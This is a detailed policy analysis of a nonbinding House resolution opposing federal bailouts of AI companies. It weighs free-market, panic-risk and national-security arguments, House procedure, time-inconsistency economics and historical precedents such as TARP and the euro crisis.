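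Casar and the institute also work together. He spoke at its Pro-Human Assembly in September, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). Semafor lists a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the proposals he has promoted. The declaration would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

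Refusing a bailout after a crash would slow AI development less than a group that wants a slowdown might hope. The chips and models would survive a bankruptcy, and a new owner without the old debts might be able to afford more research than the failed company could.

The declaration has much broader political support than the resolution. Its signers include the teachers' union, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. They agreed only with "the spirit" of the principles, so Bannon has not committed to opposing any particular rescue. His signature still suggests that Casar could find allies outside his party if he asked for less.

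### The free-market case

Dmitri Bolt's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026), which the conservative website Townhall published on 30 October, supports the refusal of bailouts on free-market grounds. His argument has four steps:

1. Companies are responsible for their failures as well as their successes, so taxpayers should not cover their losses.
2. Investors who expect no rescue have more reason to question what a company is worth, and its executives have more reason to decide carefully.
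3. Government shareholdings weaken this discipline, because officials may not let a company fail when the public owns part of it. Bolt's example is the stake that OpenAI offered the government.
4. Government stakes and bailouts lead to an uncompetitive industry, poor quality and higher prices, as he believes the rescue of General Motors and Chrysler shows.

A loan illustrates the second step. Suppose a lender might lend an AI company $100 million for one year, with a 10 percent chance that the company fails and repays only $40 million. The lender's average loss is $6 million, so it needs roughly six percentage points of extra interest to cover the risk. If the lender thinks the government would cover its losses in half of all such failures, the average loss falls to $3 million and three points are enough. The company can then borrow at a lower rate even though its business is no safer.

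Shareholders have less to gain from a rescue than lenders do. Shareholders in AIG and General Motors lost nearly everything even though the government stepped in. Investors can also misjudge a company even when they have no hope of a bailout, as buyers of internet shares did in 1999. A credible refusal to bail out companies would therefore do more to make lenders careful than to bring down share prices. That would still be valuable, because debt makes a crash dangerous to other people.

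The third step is persuasive, but a public stake can be temporary. The Treasury owned about 61 percent of General Motors after its bankruptcy and sold its last shares in December 2013, having lost more than $10 billion on the investment.

The car industry is a poor example for the fourth step. General Motors and Chrysler both went bankrupt, and the government forced out General Motors' chief executive, so the people in charge were not spared. Chrysler's longer history is a better example for Bolt. Congress agreed to guarantee up to $1.5 billion of its loans at the start of 1980, and the company needed federal help again in 2008. But Chrysler had paid off the first loans seven years early, and a failure 28 years later is hard to blame on that rescue.

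Bolt accepts the sponsors' conclusion but not all their evidence. He correctly points out that most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss came from non-cash accounting charges. He adds, also correctly, that the loss would look much less dramatic if the company's reported $2 trillion valuation held up, but the sponsors doubt that such valuations will hold up.

His reasons support only the refusal of bailouts, not federal job creation or more housing aid, which many free-market conservatives would oppose. A Republican who agreed with all of his reasons could still vote against the resolution, because the House would normally vote on the whole text, including a preamble that blames deregulation for the 2008 crisis. Casar and Waters could test Republican support by offering the first clause separately.

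In *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, Kyrylenko (2026) objects that government stakes in AI would concentrate more power in Washington. The article appeared in The New American, the magazine of the right-wing John Birch Society. Unlike Bolt's, her objection would apply even to a stake in a company that was never close to failing.

### Republicans, the industry and other Democrats

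Bolt and Kyrylenko are commentators, and there is little evidence of what Republican members of Congress think of the resolution. None joined as an original sponsor, but the preamble is so partisan that their absence is weak evidence of their views on bailouts.

A year earlier, David Sacks, speaking for the White House, ruled out a federal bailout for AI. The same week, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on X that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions. Taken at their word, both men agree with the main point of the resolution's first clause. But neither made his statement under pressure. OpenAI was raising money easily at the time, and Sacks has since left his post.

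The 13 sponsors are a small share of the more than 200 House Democrats. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is not a sponsor, but Common Dreams reported in 2025 that she opposed an AI bailout while the government was denying ordinary Americans healthcare. Her objection concerns fairness, so it would apply even if a rescue made a profit. Other members may not have had time to sign, since Casar and Waters introduced the resolution five days before an election.

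Democrats are also split over AI, according to the Miami Herald, between those who want to compromise with Republicans and those who want sweeping regulation. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has worked with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on a draft bill, while a Democratic panel that includes Ted Lieu of California has been preparing its own proposals. Members who need Republican votes for a regulatory bill have some reason to avoid a resolution that accuses the administration of conflicts of interest. Semafor nevertheless found strong interest among House Democrats in regulating AI, and Casar told the outlet that local protests against data centers were "tremors of a bigger political earthquake".

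### What voters think

Pollsters have asked a lot about AI but little, if anything, about bailing out AI companies. In the closest question, respondents chose between support for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for technology companies. Gizmodo reports that nearly 60 percent chose the workers, including 67 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 50 percent of Donald Trump's. The question did not cover people who would lose their jobs because of a crash.

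Other polls point the same way:

- Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an Associated Press poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to protect the workforce. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.
- Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that 79 percent of the public worried that the government had no plan for the displacement of whole industries.
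- In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52 percent of voters called Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47 percent said the opposite. In 2019, 58 percent had chosen the government and 35 percent the technology companies.
- The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between opposing statements. Some 69 percent wanted to prevent AI monopolies and share the benefits broadly, while 16 percent thought that concentration was natural and that policy should not punish size.

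The last poll probably overstates agreement. Its main question offered a choice between an option with humans in charge, children protected and companies accountable, and another with fast progress and few rules. Few people would choose the second, whatever they thought of a specific law.

The wording of a question would matter at least as much for a bailout. In September 2008, the Pew Research Center asked about the government potentially investing billions to keep financial institutions and markets secure, and 57 percent of respondents thought it was the right thing to do. The same week, the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg polled people on the same plan but asked whether the government should use taxpayers' dollars to rescue private financial firms, and 55 percent said no. Voters today would probably say they oppose rescuing AI companies, but many could change their minds if officials described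 the rescue as protecting their savings.

### Posts that called the resolution a bill

Some of the widest publicity for the resolution misdescribed it. More Perfect Union (2026), a progressive media outlet, announced on Substack that House Democrats had introduced a resolution "to stop the federal government from bailing out AI companies", and then called it a "bill". The post collected more than 9,400 likes. Coin Bureau, which covers cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the resolution would "BLOCK" bailouts. Bolt embedded that post in his column. He correctly calls the measure nonbinding, but the column's web address describes it as a bill banning AI bailouts.

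The resolution would not change the law, even if the House passed it unanimously. The sponsors contributed to confusion about this. In the press release, Casar said of technology billionaires who expect a bailout, "We won't let them", but the resolution gives him no power to guarantee that. Supporters who believe that Congress has already banned bailouts would have less reason to press for a law that would ban them.

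### The danger of spreading a panic

The most serious objection is that a refusal announced in advance could hurt sound firms. Suppose ten banks have lent money to data centers, and one of them is insolvent, but outsiders cannot tell which. A business with uninsured deposits would lose 10 cents on the dollar at the insolvent bank, so its expected loss at any of the ten is 1 cent. It can avoid that risk by moving its money into Treasury bills. If other large depositors do the same, all ten banks face a run. The nine sound ones then have to sell assets at panic prices, and some may become insolvent. If depositors expect the Federal Reserve to lend to sound banks, they have less reason to withdraw their money.

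Something similar happened in Europe in October 2010, when the German and French leaders met at Deauville in France and agreed that private bondholders should share the losses in future rescues of countries that use the euro. The interest rate on Ireland's ten-year bonds rose from about 6 percent to almost 9 percent in under four weeks, and Ireland asked for a rescue on 21 November. Economists disagree about how much of the rise the announcement caused, because news about Ireland's banks was also getting worse. A nonbinding House resolution would also frighten investors much less than an agreement between two governments.

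Bolt, however, hopes that risky borrowers will face higher interest rates. If lenders hear in a calm year that nobody will rescue them, they can charge more or lend less, and companies can adjust. During a panic, lenders who hear this can only pull their money out. This is a good reason for Congress to make the announcement early and not to repeat it once a run has started.

The sponsors can also answer that they oppose rescuing insolvent firms, and that the nine sound banks could still borrow. But the first clause is ambiguous and might cover all ten banks, which weakens this answer. Casar could fix this when he reintroduces the resolution by adding a sentence that supports emergency loans to solvent institutions with good collateral, and he would not have to give up anything he has publicly asked for.

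### The national security objection

A future administration might argue that the country cannot let a leading AI developer fail because China would benefit. Ortutay and Sanders note that President Trump already cites competition with China as a reason not to slow AI development. The armed forces also buy AI services from several developers, and a bankrupt developer might lose the engineers who keep those services running.

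The government has ways to protect itself without a bailout. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of sensitive American companies, including those out of bankruptcy, and the president can block them. The Defense Department can keep paying for a service while the supplier reorganizes. The department also has contracts with four AI developers, including Google, which has a large income from other businesses.

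The battery maker A123 Systems shows both the strength and the weakness of this answer. It went bankrupt in October 2012 after winning a federal grant of $249 million. Wanxiang, a Chinese car parts maker, bought most of the company for about $257 million with the committee's approval, and an American company bought its military business. The government protected its defense supplies without a rescue, but a Chinese owner acquired technology that American taxpayers had helped to pay for. An administration that cared more about AI than the government had cared about batteries could refuse a similar sale, though creditors might then receive less.

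None of these powers would stop engineers from taking jobs abroad, but a bailout would be an expensive way to solve that problem. The government could offer the engineers retention pay through the bankruptcy court, or hire some of them, for a tiny fraction of the cost of repaying the company's lenders.

Another argument against a rescue concerns security. West told senators that the incentives behind the AI industry were concentrating risk in ways that could damage national and economic security. On that view, a bailout that kept the country dependent on a few indebted companies would leave it just as exposed to the next failure.

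### If there is no bubble

Critics can also object that the sponsors assume a bubble that may not exist. The preamble does treat one as likely, and its evidence is mixed. But in the draft, Casar (2026) writes only that a collapse "could have serious consequences for the economy", and if none comes, the House will have no rescue to oppose. Bolt is relaxed about AI valuations but still does not want taxpayers to guarantee them. West adds that the industry's concentration could do great harm "whether or not the 'AI bubble' bursts".

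A better version of the objection is that a temporary slump could make a good company insolvent. Suppose a company owes $6 billion and its data center, worth $10 billion last year, would now sell for $4 billion. If AI demand recovers, the center may be worth $8 billion in two years, and letting the company fail would look like a mistake.

Bankruptcy can deal with this case too. The creditors could exchange their $6 billion of debt for ownership of the company and wait. If the data center's value recovers to $8 billion, they end up with $2 billion more than they were owed, before interest and legal costs. The center keeps operating throughout. The former shareholders miss the recovery, but they had borrowed more than the business could keep up payments on in a bad year. The plan fails only if the creditors cannot afford to wait, which might be true of a private credit fund whose own lenders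 want their money back.

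## Whether the promise could be adopted, believed and kept

House Resolution 1642 lapses on 3 January 2027, when the 119th Congress ends. Casar wants a vote early in the next Congress, or sooner if an opportunity arises, according to Luckey. Republicans control the House schedule until January, so Casar will almost certainly have to reintroduce the resolution under a new number and collect his cosponsors again.

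### How a resolution reaches the floor

After a member introduces a resolution, the speaker refers it to one or more committees, and most resolutions go no further. A committee can amend a resolution and report it to the House, where it joins a calendar of measures awaiting action. A place on the calendar doesn't guarantee a vote. The House can take up a resolution like Casar's in four main ways:

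- By unanimous consent, which any member can block by objecting.
- Under suspension of the rules, a shortcut that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments. The resolution then needs two-thirds of the votes, or 290 if all 435 members take part.
- Under a special rule, which the Rules Committee writes and the House adopts by majority. The resolution itself then needs only a majority, or 218 votes if everyone takes part.
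- Through a discharge petition, with which 218 members can force a vote even if the leadership objects.

Casar's realistic route to getting the resolution adopted is a special rule from the Rules Committee. Suspending the rules instead would take a two-thirds vote, so dozens of Republicans would have to support a preamble that accuses a Republican administration of conflicts of interest. The speaker effectively controls the Rules Committee, so Hakeem Jeffries of New York, whom House Democrats have chosen as the next speaker, would decide whether to use a special rule. Jeffries, who is not a sponsor, could bring the resolution to the floor without waiting for another committee to approve it.

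The House adopts many statements of opinion by voice vote, which leaves no record of who supported them. To hold members to the promise later, the sponsors would need a recorded vote, which as few as 44 members can demand.

### What the midterms changed

Winning the House gave Democrats control of the schedule, which Casar needs most. It may also make Waters, who is 88, the chair of the Financial Services Committee, but Sean Casten of Illinois, who is 54, is challenging her. Roll Call's *‘Tough road’ seen for Waters’ rivals at Financial Services* (2026) reported in October that most of the committee's Democrats backed her, and that Casten would focus on how climate change affects the financial sector. *Jeffries neutral in Financial Services Committee clash* (Wu and Mueller, 2026) reported that party leaders were staying out of the contest.

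The Steering and Policy Committee, a party panel, votes on committee posts. Jeffries was still naming its leaders on 2 December (Office of Debbie Wasserman Schultz, *Speaker-Designate Jeffries Announces Wasserman Schultz as Co-Chair of Steering & Policy Committee*, 2026). Three days later, Waters was still asking colleagues to let her lead Financial Services for two final years, according to Political Wire's *Maxine Waters Pushes to Keep Her Post* (2026).

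Jeffries can bypass the committee, so a defeat for Waters would not stop the resolution. It would have more effect on the hearings and bills that follow, because the chair decides which ones the committee takes up. Waters told American Banker's *Q&A* (2026) that she was "very interested in private equity, AI and asset managers". Hearings on those subjects could reveal which lenders would lose money in an AI crash. She also wants to concentrate on housing, deposit insurance and cyberattacks on banks, so she will have to divide her attention between these and the resolution.

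The House passed two bills to restrict section 13(3) between 2015 and 2017, but neither became law. Manríquez therefore overstates the effect of the midterms in arguing that they made binding limits on section 13(3) and the Exchange Stabilization Fund "a live question for the first time". Elizabeth Warren is next in line to lead the Senate Banking Committee, which improves the chances of such limits, but most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. President Trump can also veto any bill Congress sends him before January 2029, whereas a House resolution faces neither a filibuster nor a veto.

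### A unanimous committee vote that led nowhere

House Resolution 1007, the bipartisan statement on AI in finance and housing, had a much easier start than Casar's resolution. The Financial Services Committee approved it 54 to 0 on 22 January 2026, six days after its introduction, and reported it to the House on 19 March, when it went on the House Calendar. The House of Representatives' *HRES 1007* (2026) listed no floor vote as of June. Unless the House acts by 3 January, this resolution will lapse too.

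Members could agree on the resolution because it requires so little of them. In the version the committee reported, the House would say that the Financial Services Committee should "safeguard taxpayer interests as emerging technologies continue to evolve". A supporter of bailouts could accept that, since officials generally defend rescues as protecting taxpayers from something worse. A lender couldn't tell from the clause what Congress would do in a crisis.

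House leaders have little reason to use floor time on a statement nobody opposes, but more reason to schedule one that embarrasses the other party. In November 2025 the Republican majority held a vote on a resolution denouncing socialism, which passed 285 to 98 and split the Democrats. Casar's resolution could get a vote for the same reason, since Republicans would have to either endorse its preamble or appear to support bailouts for billionaires. But such a vote would make the promise less believable, because lenders would expect it to last only as long as the Democratic majority.

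### Why a promise not to rescue is hard to keep

Even if every member sincerely opposed bailouts, lenders would have reason to doubt the promise. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the general problem with the example of a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will not build dams or levees. But people know that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government will find it cheaper to protect them than to let them flood, so they build anyway and the government ends up building the levees.

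Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best plan to announce beforehand is no longer the best action when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott's work on it contributed to their 2004 Nobel Prize. A simplified version of their mathematics shows where the best plan and the best later action differ. Let W be the country's welfare, p the amount of help the government gives in a crisis, and x the amount of risky lending beforehand, which depends on how much help lenders expect.

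- During the crisis the lending has already happened, so an official treats x as fixed and increases p until a little more help does no further good: ∂W/∂p = 0.
- A planner choosing in advance would also count the effect of expected help on lending: ∂W/∂p + (∂W/∂x)(dx/dp) = 0.

The extra term is negative when the prospect of help encourages harmful lending, so the planner would offer less help than the official eventually gives. They would choose the same amount only if lenders ignored the prospect of help or if their extra lending did no harm.

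Kydland and Prescott argue that the problem arises because nothing makes later officials consider how their choices shaped earlier expectations. It can arise even when officials are not weak, shortsighted or corrupt. "It is hard to fault a policymaker acting consistently," they write, meaning one who does whatever is best at each moment.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a rescue after an AI crash would cost the country $60 billion, while refusing one would cost $150 billion in lost output. If lenders expect a rescue, they lend carelessly and the chance of a crash is 20 percent, compared with 5 percent if they expect a refusal.

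| What lenders expect | What the government does | Chance of a crash | Cost of a crash | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Rescues | 20 percent | $60 billion | $12 billion |
| Refusal | Refuses | 5 percent | $150 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Refusal | Rescues | 5 percent | $60 billion | $3 billion |
| Rescue | Refuses | 20 percent | $150 billion | $30 billion |

A promise not to rescue AI companies is better than a policy of rescuing them if lenders believe it and the government keeps it. The result is better still if lenders believe the promise and the government then breaks it. Lenders may doubt the promise for that reason, and they would stop believing it after one such rescue. The worst result is a promise that nobody believes and the government keeps anyway, because the country gets both the reckless lending and the full damage of the crash.

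Something like this happened in 2008. The government arranged help for Bear Stearns in March, and its creditors escaped losses. Lehman Brothers' creditors could reasonably expect similar treatment, but Lehman went bankrupt in September. Officials argued that they had no legal way to save it, but whatever the reason, the refusal came too late to make anyone more careful.

A promise can also allow for exceptions. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action in all circumstances, such as "no flood relief, period", from rules that vary the response with the circumstances. A rule that allowed loans to solvent banks and refused them to insolvent AI companies would be easier to keep than a complete ban, because officials would face less pressure to break it. That is another reason for the sponsors to clarify their first clause.

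### How lenders would price the promise

Bolt's free-market argument depends on lenders charging more when they expect no rescue. A simple formula gives the extra interest they need to cover their expected losses:

extra interest = chance of default × share lost in a default × (1 − chance of rescue)

Suppose an AI developer has a 5 percent chance of defaulting within a year, and its lenders would lose 60 percent of their money if it did. If the lenders expect no rescue, they need 5 percent × 60 percent, or 3 percentage points, of extra interest to cover the risk. If they think there is a 50 percent chance of a rescue, they need 1.5 points. If a promise from Congress lowers that chance to 40 percent, they need 1.8 points.

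On a $10 billion loan, that promise would cost the developer an extra $30 million a year. The extra cost might persuade it to cancel a doubtful data center, but it would not stop a company that expected its revenue to double. A nonbinding resolution would probably change expectations less. If it reduced the chance of rescue from 50 to 48 percent, the developer would pay an extra $6 million a year.

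The formula leaves out several things. Lenders usually want extra compensation for uncertainty, especially for losses that come when their other investments are also doing badly. Higher interest can itself make a weak company more likely to default. A rescue may cover only some lenders. These effects would change the amounts, but lenders would still charge more when they thought a rescue less likely.

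Casar has good reason to make sure he would win a vote before forcing one, because a loss could backfire. Lenders might conclude that the House was more willing to rescue AI companies than they had thought. If they put the chance of rescue at 60 percent, then by the same formula they would need only 1.2 points of extra interest, and the developer could borrow more cheaply than before.

### When every lender takes the same risk

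A government may be able to let one lender fail but not ten. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) models this problem. In the model, banks choose how much to rely on short-term debt, which lets them expand but leaves them in trouble if they suddenly need new money. The government can help by making borrowing cheaper, but doing so affects the whole economy, and much of the cost is the same however many banks are in trouble.

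Suppose such an intervention costs $40 billion, and each lender that fails without help costs the economy $10 billion. If only one lender has gambled on data centers and fails, the government saves $30 billion by doing nothing. If ten have done the same, their failures would cost $100 billion, and the government saves $60 billion by stepping in. Each lender therefore has a reason to copy the others. As Farhi and Tirole put it, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." A lender that gambled alone would not be rescued, and one that stayed cautious while the others gambled would earn less in good years and gain little from the rescue.

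This suggests that AI lending could become riskier as more institutions join it, even if no individual lender expects special treatment. It also suggests that size may not be the main problem. In the model, breaking large banks into small ones achieves nothing, because the small banks can all take the same risk. The model fits private credit funds less well, because many of them depend less on short-term debt than banks do.

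In their model, Farhi and Tirole also treat interest rate cuts as a kind of bailout. Most people would not use the word that way, and the resolution does not specifically oppose such cuts. If the Federal Reserve cut rates by three percentage points in a recession, every company with variable-rate debt would benefit, and a developer with $20 billion of it would save $600 million a year. Savers would bear part of the cost through lower returns. Congress could hardly forbid rate cuts, since they also help families with mortgages and firms that have nothing to do with AI. Lenders can therefore expect some help in a crash even if every member of Congress keeps the promise.

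In a 2010 paper, the economists V. V. Chari and Patrick Kehoe ask whether concern for its reputation can make a government refuse a bailout. As Farhi and Tirole summarize it, some wasteful liquidations are necessary because the threat of liquidation gives people better incentives beforehand. The government is tempted to prevent each one, but it may resist if a single rescue would convince everyone that more would follow, since the future harm could then outweigh the immediate benefit.

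This kind of reputation suits an institution that expects to face the same choice many times. Congress is a poor fit because all House members face election every two years, and many who vote in 2027 may have left before an AI crash. Those who remain would be blamed immediately for a depression, while their successors might face the consequences of encouraging reckless lending.

Both pairs of economists favor regulation before a crisis. Farhi and Tirole recommend limiting short-term debt or requiring banks to hold more assets they can quickly turn into cash. If regulation is expensive, they would apply it only to the institutions the government would be most tempted to save. Regulation is more promising than a vow to refuse bailouts because it reduces the harm that refusing would do. For AI, regulators could limit how much capital a bank puts at risk in data center loans, including loans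 it makes through private credit funds. The reforms that Casar and Waters mention only briefly could therefore do more to prevent a bailout than their promise.

### What happened to earlier refusals

The House reversed itself within four days in 2008. On 29 September it voted 228 to 205 against a bill to create the Troubled Asset Relief Program. The Standard and Poor's 500 fell almost 9 percent that day. The Senate then passed a revised bill, and the House approved it on 3 October by 263 to 171.

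| House vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2008 | 205 | 228 |
| 3 October 2008 | 263 | 171 |

Fifty-eight members switched from no to yes, partly because share prices had fallen and partly because the Senate had raised the limit on deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000 and added popular tax breaks. These changes let members say that they had voted on a different bill. In an AI rescue, a leader who was short of votes could similarly add unemployment benefits or help for pension funds.

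The resolution's own sponsors split over the rescue. Waters supported it both times, Brad Sherman opposed it both times, and André Carson switched from no to yes. The episode shows how quickly a crisis can change votes, but none of the sponsors had signed a formal promise beforehand, so it doesn't show how well a public pledge would hold.

Even a binding promise can fail. The treaty behind the euro provides that no member country is liable for another's debts. In the mid-2000s, investors still charged Greece only about a quarter of a percentage point more than Germany for ten-year loans, though some may have underestimated the risk of default. In May 2010 the other euro countries agreed to lend Greece €80 billion, and the European Court of Justice later ruled that the treaty allowed such loans under strict conditions. Private bondholders took large losses in 2012, but only after governments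 had lent Greece enough to repay many earlier creditors in full.

The United States has had more success with its own states. In the early 1840s, eight states and the territory of Florida defaulted after borrowing heavily for canals, railroads and banks. Congress declined to take over their debts. Many states then wrote borrowing limits into their constitutions, and investors learned to judge each state by its own finances. The refusal was convincing because it also hurt the federal government, which angry foreign lenders cut off from credit for a time.

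The best evidence on banks also reflects the combined effect of new laws and a costly failure. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, by Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu, compared what the largest American banks paid to borrow before and after Lehman's bankruptcy, at similar levels of insolvency risk. Lenders charged considerably more afterward, which implies that they thought a rescue much less likely.

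The interest formula shows how this inference works. Suppose lenders facing a 5 percent chance of default used to charge 1.2 percentage points of interest for that risk and now charge 1.8. If they would lose 60 percent of their money in a default, the chance of rescue has fallen from 60 to 40 percent. If they would lose only 40 percent, it has fallen from 40 to 10 percent. Rescue has become less likely in both cases, but the exact probabilities depend on the assumed loss.

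This finding supports the view that bailout expectations can change. It is weaker support for a House resolution, because lenders had just watched Lehman fail and Congress had created new procedures for winding down large financial firms. A statement without a new law or a real loss would probably have much less effect. The rescues of 2020 and 2023 may also have revived some of the old expectations.

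### Binding alternatives

Congress could make a rescue harder by changing the law, and the most useful change to section 13(3) would be a stricter solvency test. The Federal Reserve can now rely partly on a certificate from the borrower's chief executive. Congress could instead require bank examiners or outside accountants to estimate the value of the borrower's assets, although any estimate would be rough in a panic.

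Elizabeth Warren tried something similar in 2015, when she and David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, introduced a bill that would have required regulators to certify that borrowers were solvent and, in general, to charge them at least five percentage points more than the Treasury pays. It did not become law. At that rate, a sound bank that needed $30 billion during a run would pay at least $125 million a month more than the Treasury would on the same debt. The bank could afford this for a short time, but it might put off borrowing until its position was worse. That delay could spread the panic.

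Congress could bar the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to lend to American companies or absorb the Federal Reserve's losses unless both chambers approved. This would close the widest gap in the present rules, but it would also have prevented the guarantee that stopped the run on money market funds in 2008. A compromise would let the Treasury act alone for 30 days and then require a vote.

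The House could also bind itself a little without the Senate or the president. It adopts its own rules at the start of each Congress, and in January it could require a three-fifths vote for any bill that gives money to an insolvent AI company. A simple majority could still waive that rule, but members would have to vote publicly to do so. In 1995 Republicans adopted a three-fifths rule for increases in income tax rates, and the House waived it more than once in the following years.

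| Measure | Who must approve it | What it would restrict | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| House resolution | The House | Nothing | Members can ignore it |
| Three-fifths rule for AI rescue bills | The House | New money from Congress | A majority can waive it |
| Stricter solvency test under section 13(3) | Congress and the president | Federal Reserve emergency loans | Slower help for sound banks |
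| Limits on the Exchange Stabilization Fund | Congress and the president | Treasury loans and guarantees | Less able to stop a sudden run |
| Limits on banks' AI lending | Regulators, under existing powers or a new law | Losses before a crisis | Less credit for sound projects |

Congress can repeal even a law in a crisis, but officials who want to exceed its limits must ask Congress first, so lenders cannot count on receiving help overnight. However, the president would have to sign such a law now, and presidents rarely want less freedom to act. Quartz reported that the White House opposed an AI bailout, so Democrats could test its sincerity by sending it a narrow bill.

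### The case for a nonbinding statement

The resolution's supporters can argue that a political promise still influences members of Congress. The resolution only states what the House "opposes" and "affirms", but the Congressional Progressive Caucus says that the cosponsors "commit" to avoiding a response like the one in 2008. A member who votes for the resolution and later for a bailout will face advertisements about it. Knowing this, the member may demand harsher terms for the companies or refuse to support a bailout at all.

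Political pledges have worked this way before. Since 1986, the group Americans for Tax Reform has asked candidates to sign a promise not to raise income taxes. The promise has no legal force. George H. W. Bush made a similar one in 1988 and accepted a tax increase in 1990. He lost the next election, though a weak economy also hurt him. For decades afterward, Republicans in Congress rarely voted to raise income tax rates.

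A bailout pledge would be harder to enforce than the tax pledge. Tax bills come up in every Congress, so voters and activists have many chances to punish a broken promise. A financial crisis may come once in a decade, when voters are also worried about their jobs and savings. A Republican can keep the tax pledge by leaving the law alone, but keeping a bailout pledge may mean letting banks close. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve could also carry out many rescues without a vote in Congress, so members could keep their promise and quietly welcome the result.

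The pledge would matter most if a company needed new capital, because the government could not repeat the bank investments of 2008 without Congress. If 218 members had publicly promised to vote no, a Treasury secretary and AI companies' lenders would know that such a plan might fail, and the secretary would have more reason to prepare for the company's bankruptcy. The resolution has 13 sponsors so far, far too few to have this effect.

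Lenders will also notice how Democrats treat the industry before any crash. Critics have already accused some Democrats of helping the industry with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a bill to speed up construction permits. *The AI Bailout begins with BAAJA* (Raskin and Karlsson, 2026) and *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) both call the bill a bailout. The first also objects that Democrats are rushing it through before newly elected members arrive, and that it would remove laws requiring public input on data centers.

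That label doesn't really fit. Like the subsidies on the AI Now Institute's list, faster permits do not rescue a failing company, so the resolution would not cover the bill. But easier permits could lead to more data centers and more borrowing, which would make it more painful to refuse a bailout later. A member who votes for the permitting bill in December and the resolution in January would be promising to refuse bailouts just after voting for a bill that could make refusing harder.
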